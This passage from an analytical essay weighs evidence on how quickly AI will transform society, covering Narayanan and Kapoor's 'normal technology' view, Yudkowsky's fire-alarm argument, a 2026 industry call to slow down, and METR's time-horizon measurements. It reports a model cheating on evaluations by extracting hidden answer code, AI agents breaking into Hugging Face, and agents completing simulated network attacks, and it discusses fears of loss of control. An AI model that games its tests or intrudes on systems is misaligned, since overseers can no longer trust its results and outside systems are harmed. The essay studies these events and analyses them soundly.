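Narayanan's account of software engineering could explain the gap. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing and maintenance. AI speeds up the middle part, which he says was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, if a third of the job goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, output rises by about 27%, close to the 30% in the study. The match is partly luck, since 180% was the top of the range and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. The missing downloads suggest that demand for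 more software is another limit.

Even basic facts about the present can be hard to establish. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists translators among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said translators' employment had remained more or less stable. Both claims could be true of different groups of translators, but a forecaster using translation jobs as an indicator would have to find out which groups.

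### Why slow effects may be weak evidence

If adaptation takes decades, we should expect small economic effects today almost regardless of how capable AI is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of superintelligence within five years. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing effects this small if superintelligence is that close, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing them should lower her forecast only to about 7%.

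Large effects could be misleading too. Narayanan thinks that today's models would transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as people gradually removed the barriers to using them. Rapid growth in 2040 might therefore show only that companies had learned to use the AI of 2026. A sudden change would be stronger evidence of new capabilities, but by then it might be too late to prepare. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

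The most capable systems may also do their first important work inside the companies that build them. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, and none of the figures above would show an acceleration there until its results reached customers. Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Testing a new medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however quickly an AI designs it. This is a good reason to expect cures to come slowly, but it is less persuasive about computer code, which a company or an attacker can use as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army could use AI on a large scale without waiting for businesses or consumers to adopt it.

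Harm doesn't require wide adoption either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but is much more worried about hacking and biological risks. They argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release. Governments' reluctance to invest in resilience is a serious difficulty for this proposal, and the paper discusses the reasons for it.

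Low reliability limits attackers less than it limits businesses, because an attacker may need only one success, while a company needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking into a system would have about a 64% chance of getting in at least once in 20 independent attempts. Outsiders may not hear about the break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that European reporting rules have important gaps, and cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal to illustrate the risk that incidents go unreported.

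### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new model, whether impressive or disappointing, shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their theory. They even objected when people adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. This is consistent with their theory, which is about how abilities turn into effects, but it means that most of the evidence other forecasters use can't count against the theory.

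They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they say its arrival would make them more likely to be wrong, and they want an early warning system for it. They also plan to turn their agent leaderboard into a system for detecting when agents have the abilities needed to transform various fields. They regard these abilities as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. So they would track capabilities too, but how long the effects took to follow would be the most informative measure. Makrehchi suggests a similar test in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies, but if it overwhelms them within months, a break with that pattern is more likely.

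Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are easier to test in principle. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This seems to count against the second prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A decisive experiment would have to test whether AI can talk people into something clearly bad for them, and few ethics committees would approve that.

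Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, made predictions in 2021 that proved remarkably accurate about the technology. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that he has acknowledged getting the technology's effects on society wrong. This error is a reason to distrust predictions that go straight from capabilities to social effects, but it doesn't show that his expectations about capabilities are wrong. Slow adoption wouldn't show that either, if he expects the acceleration to begin inside AI companies. It would be better evidence against an intelligence explosion if AI did nearly all the research at a company and progress still didn't speed up.

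## The case that no marker will be agreed in time

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want anyone to judge their theory by the latest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and disagrees with them about almost everything else, but he doesn't expect a demonstration to settle the argument either. In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that people will still be disputing the signs when AGI arrives. If he is right, a forecaster could choose an excellent marker, see it appear and revise her estimate correctly, but still fail to persuade anyone else to act.

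### Smoke and alarms

The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened over nothing. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only people who appear calm.

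On this account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and Yudkowsky can't remember an alarm that turned out to be a real fire. But people who see smoke may stay in their seats, while people who hear an alarm can walk out without looking foolish, because everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too.

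Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs that advanced AI is close, but none that gets people to agree that it is. Part of his evidence is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most people learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima.

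Yudkowsky chose these cases knowing how they ended, and a fair test would also count technologies that experts expected soon but that never came. The 10% chance Fermi allowed may even have been reasonable in 1939. But the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that not seeing how to do something feels much the same to an expert whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty.

Experts also tend to judge how far away superintelligence is by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, even as the tools improve, because experts work on problems that students can't solve. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

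Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and high scores on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, researchers made a large advance on the schemas, though not large enough to prove the prediction wrong. The silence struck Yudkowsky more, because he thought people who could rule out AGI for decades should have had a list of easier things to rule out for two years.

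He concludes that nothing short of a working AGI will be a sign that everybody accepts. He suggests that people who say they are too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same 50% chance of arriving by some date and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty about AGI had been holding them back.

### Chess, Go and conversation

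Yudkowsky partly defends sceptics against the common accusation that they move the goalposts by deciding, each time a machine does something, that it never required intelligence. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When AI succeeds at one of them, part of what people learn is that the task was easier than they thought.

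This defence could excuse ignoring any result, so it needs a test. Giving a success less weight is reasonable if the objection is about how the system did the task, or if the sceptic raised it before the system succeeded.

Chess passes that check. Some people had thought that beating the world champion would require progress towards general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them with rules that engineers had tuned for chess. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and no broader advance came from it. Anyone who looked at the method had good reason to leave their timelines roughly unchanged.

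Go is a harder case. Before AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some people had listed Go among the things AI would do only when the end was near, while others had expected it to take another ten years or more. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's techniques were much more general than Deep Blue's, and he revised his views significantly. AlphaZero later succeeded at chess with similar methods, which supported his view, so people who dismissed AlphaGo as another Deep Blue were ignoring a real difference. Still, these programs needed exact rules and huge numbers of practice games, and today's leading language models came mostly from a different line of research.

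In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for human in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then say which was human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Few people treated this as the arrival of AGI. Researchers had complained for decades that the test rewards imitation more than thought, so those who had already objected were consistent in discounting the result. Five minutes of small talk also requires very little planning.

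But others had set conversation as their standard. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that, shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human". AI can now hold the conversation, and agents can do much of the work for a paper, though the authors who judged the agents' results in Kirgis and colleagues' test rejected them. A sceptic who cited AI's inability to converse in 2017, and cites its unreliability in 2026 without having changed his timelines in between, has moved the goalposts.

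### The Olympiad forecast

The best-documented marker is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about when AI would reach that standard. Christiano gave an 8% chance of a gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of AI solving the contest's hardest problem (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold at 16% or higher, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 8%.

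Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That implies he thought a gold was twice as likely if such AI would arrive by then as if it wouldn't. A gold might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%, while a silver or bronze wouldn't change either probability.

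He also calculated how much the result should change their relative credibility as forecasters. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would give him one "bit" of credit, which in principle doubles his weight relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%. Readers objected that doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

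OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that the forecast event had happened. His narrower prediction, about the hardest problem, held up, partly because of how he had worded it. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rules the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which it did not solve. In 2025 both companies' models solved the first five problems but not problem 6.

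Before an AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, several readers had given a good reason to discount such a result. They pointed out that software can solve most Olympiad geometry mechanically, and that in a lucky year a program with a few specialised solvers might win without much general ability. This objection didn't apply to the language models that won gold in 2025, because they wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. However, the objection that mathematics is unusually easy to train on still applies.

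This episode counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's thesis. Two people with very different views publicly gave probabilities for the same marker. Christiano also said in advance how much reaching it should change his views, and he accepted afterwards that AI had reached it. But he had warned that the result would reveal little about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, because they hadn't found a question on which those disagreements led to different predictions. After AI won the gold, one reader admitted losing track of which theories had produced the two forecasts. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but at 16% he too had thought the gold unlikely.

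### Fourteen months

Forecasters now have less time to agree on a marker. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best AI scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

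The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version has 43 Tier 4 problems. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to only about 9% on a test without errors.

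AI went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to finishing it in fourteen months, and Epoch was still correcting the questions three months before AI finished. A test's designers need time to find its flaws, other researchers need time to check whether success depends on a shortcut, and both have to persuade people who never liked the test. If AI passes in the meantime, people will have to start arguing about what the result means when they already know which answer suits them. If a committee spent two years agreeing on a test of long-term planning, AI might pass the test before it was published.

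### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In *Beyond fire alarms* she is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but argues that people rarely need one. Even real fire alarms don't reliably do what he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed where they were while a fire alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to.

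Grace also questions what the original experiment shows. Most of the students who ignored the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas". The students may have been hiding their fear even from themselves, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it can also be sensible to treat other people's calm as evidence, and an experiment with fake smoke can't show how groups behave in real danger.

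She thinks people's response to danger normally builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and someone goes to look. Each worried person makes it less embarrassing for the next to speak. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few scientists raised the problem, the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence was strong, and national bans on the responsible chemicals followed. Similarly, in genetic engineering, a few researchers worried about certain experiments and others opposed them until the Asilomar conference agreed on precautions. Even Hiroshima didn't work as an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, since Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

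These examples have the same weakness as those of flight and fission, because we remember the warnings that people eventually heeded. Grace doesn't claim that escalation always works, and she admits that it may not be enough for AI. But her examples show that people can act on a risk without a moment when everyone agrees.

Her most useful observation is that people have to create a signal everyone recognises, as they did with fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it sounds. They can do this without looking frightened because nothing is burning yet. If AI has no such alarm, that may be mainly because nobody has built one.

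### What happened in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported 1,224 by the next. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

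Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the two main worries behind it are the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier that month and the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the growing support for a slowdown back to April, when Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause.

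In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress in capabilities. He gave the same two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step.

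Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study. By his argument, markers can show when slowing down would be worthwhile, as well as when danger is close. But the best time to slow down would then come only once the dangerous abilities have begun to appear.

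*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), published the same day as the essay, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both replied favourably. But President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's response was hostile, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

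Others distrusted the source of the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Most employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't sign the July letter. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also noticed that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, since many people avoid petitions that concern their employer.

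Yudkowsky's narrow claim, that no sign will win everyone's agreement before AGI, still holds. The signatories reached agreement partly by leaving out what they disagreed about. Their letter names no ability or event that should trigger a slowdown and gives no probability of disaster. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without sharing one view of the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it hides too much. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that someone would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it. Even a threshold written in advance did not produce agreement. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

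His broader prediction has done worse. He expected any general alarm to come from terrible reasoning and to concern relatively trivial dangers, but the signatories were worried about self-improving AI and loss of control, which he had warned about for years. They also work close to the frontier, where he said the best knowledge would be. He had listed "when their personal jobs do not give them a sense of everything being difficult" as one of the signs scientists were waiting for. OpenAI's Geoff Penington, explaining why he signed, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Grace's picture of gradual escalation fits the months from April to September much better than the idea that people would pretend not to notice.

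Embarrassment also explains little of the remaining inaction. Someone who leaves a smoky room loses nothing if there is no fire, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but each has reason not to go first. It estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI. A marker that everyone accepted would not remove that problem, but it could give companies and governments a fixed point at which to slow down together.

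Escalation may also be too slow. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, came eleven years after the National Academy's report. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be able to take over the entire internet.

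## What the length of tasks AI completes says about planning

The most widely watched measure of AI agents is METR's time horizon. The best model's horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours a year later. But long tasks vary in how much planning they need, and some need hardly any, so this rise doesn't by itself show that AI is moving quickly towards the planning threshold.

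### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

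The model then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ H)^b]

Here t is the time people take to complete a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives a success rate of one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds at a third of tasks that take twice its horizon and two thirds of tasks that take half its horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

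The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and an AI agent usually finishes them several times faster than people do. The human times also come from newcomers to the project. Someone who already knew it would often be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

METR tries to leave out tasks that are long only because they contain a lot of work. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The steps in such a task depend on one another, as the planning threshold requires, but an agent can get through them by reacting to each problem as it appears, without looking far ahead. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better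 ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. These abilities help an agent carry out a long plan but don't show that it can make one.

### The end of the scale

METR estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview it reported only "at least 16 hours", and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

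The uncertainty was already large before models reached that point. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Longer tasks would help, but timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A third way of scoring the cheating gave 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about four and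 a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR is right not to count cheating as software skill. For judging the planning threshold, though, some of Sol's failures were more informative than its successes. A model that works out for itself how to reach the answer key has made a plan its testers didn't foresee, which is what supporters of the threshold worry about.

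Researchers also disagree about how fast horizons are growing. The original paper found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that starts with a 12-hour horizon, and it counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours.

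| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 27 months |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 17 months |
| AISI, for the 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 16 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

Counting from February 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks between early 2027 and spring 2028. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

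The doubling times seem more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is longer raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than they look, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

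METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new measurements add tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

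### Half the time and four times in five

A person who depends on a plan usually needs better odds than one in two. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025 that predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as its half-life:

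P(success) = 2^(−t ÷ H)

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which this equals 0.8, which is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) × H, or about 0.32 × H. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The table adds two earlier OpenAI models, using figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
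|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, but the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. Users can therefore give the newer model much longer jobs if they can tolerate failure half the time, but not if they need it to succeed four times in five.

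Ord's prediction is just as far off for long tasks. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, success falls to 20% on tasks of about 52 hours, but with Ord's constant chance of failure it would fall that low at about 11 hours. So Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and better on long ones.

One possible explanation is that an agent is most likely to fail early, by misunderstanding the task, and tends to finish if it gets past that point. Another is that the tasks differ in ways that have little to do with length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average over such tasks reflects which kinds of work the model can do more than how long it can keep working. When an agent has to make a new plan in an unfamiliar place, there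 are no past attempts to show whether it can do the task.

Part of the gap may also come from METR's method. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model starts succeeding at some very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can drop even though it hasn't got worse at short tasks. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends over the years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, and others have put it nearer three. Either figure is far above 27 minutes, so the stagnation at 80% on METR's tasks didn't last.

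The slow decline in success with task length, seen in Opus 4.5's curve, may have lasted longer in ordinary research work. OpenAI's November 2026 update to *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones. The estimated rate was 35%, a slower decline than the model implies.

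If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range and draw METR's curve through the two points, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially so far below two hours. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, and Google's at about nine. He concludes that AI's real abilities are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data predict. That seems right for work that has to succeed most of the time, but too pessimistic for work where succeeding half the time is enough.

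### Long jobs made of short ones

The most impressive long tasks have been in software. In a 2026 post, Greenblatt estimated the 50% horizon for very large programming jobs that don't need new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He put it at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, perhaps 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had set agents to work on two large software projects with an hour or two of guidance, and judged that they did several months of useful work. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents to keep going when they considered themselves finished.

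Greenblatt explains this by how an agent can work when its results are easy to check. It writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and keeps the changes that help. A bad decision wastes some time, but the tests usually expose it. When he tried an AI research task in which good ideas mattered more, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress.

In one example from outside an experiment, AI agents helped move Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The job came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than any team could write by hand. But moving a program to another language suits AI agents unusually well, because the old program already does everything the new one has to do. Nobody has to decide what to build, and agents can look at the original whenever they are unsure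 what some part should do.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that such jobs need a long horizon. He proposed asking how long each person would have to stay on the project if the supply of people were unlimited and everyone left after the same number of hours. When a program is being ported, a newcomer could pick one failing test, see how the original program handles that case, fix the port and leave. A team of such newcomers might finish a project that would take one person years, even if each stayed only a few days. METR excludes tasks that people can trivially split up. A port isn't trivially divisible, because its parts have to work together, but it can still consist mostly of short pieces of work.

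Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the horizon, measured this way, was only a few days. He replied that an AI able to do a week's work at a time could still greatly speed up AI research if it could take on huge jobs in small pieces. His argument is a good reason to treat the Bun port as serious evidence about automated research. The port is much weaker evidence about the planning threshold, because agents could plausibly do such work long before they could plan for months. Dividing up the work is itself a form of planning, but in Greenblatt's experiments a harness he had built did some of it.

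### Thirty-two steps in order

A better test of long plans would contain many steps that an agent can't hand out to separate workers. AISI has one in cybersecurity, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16.

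If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, an agent that finished three times in ten would have about a 96% chance of success at each step and would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos averaged slightly more, although with ten attempts the difference could easily be chance. Either way, splitting up the work can't explain how an agent often gets through 20 or more dependent steps.

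However, AISI pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders who could notice the intruder and change the passwords. The designers had also built a route through the network, so the agent could assume that one existed. The exercise is therefore a good test of whether an agent can carry out a long plan, but a weaker test of whether it can devise a novel one, and it doesn't test whether the agent can cope with other actors.

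### Work that involves other people

METR's own tasks have the same gap, since none of them involves going back and forth with a person. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, points out that they are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. If the trend reached a horizon of three years, nobody would know whether that meant an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

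Self-contained tasks become less realistic as they get longer. A programmer can often spend two hours alone with a bug, so a self-contained two-hour task is fairly realistic. Over six months, customers change requirements, colleagues leave, and other teams build incompatible software. A six-month task without any of this would be unusual, and success at it would be poor evidence of an AI's ability to plan around other people's plans.

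METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in several other areas, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI had to use a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on that work. The planning threshold requires generality, so a forecaster who uses it should give the shorter horizon at least as much weight as the longer one.

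Progress may also vary more between kinds of task than the headline trend shows. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% that involved starting the training, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

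METR has started to test some of what its old tasks left out. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. To design a useful evaluation, a model has to work out what METR's researchers need to know, and software tests can't check whether it has. Better instructions might have helped. But if a model can work through a day or two of programming and still can't propose one useful evaluation, extending its time horizon won't fix that problem.

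## What many agents do in a shared environment

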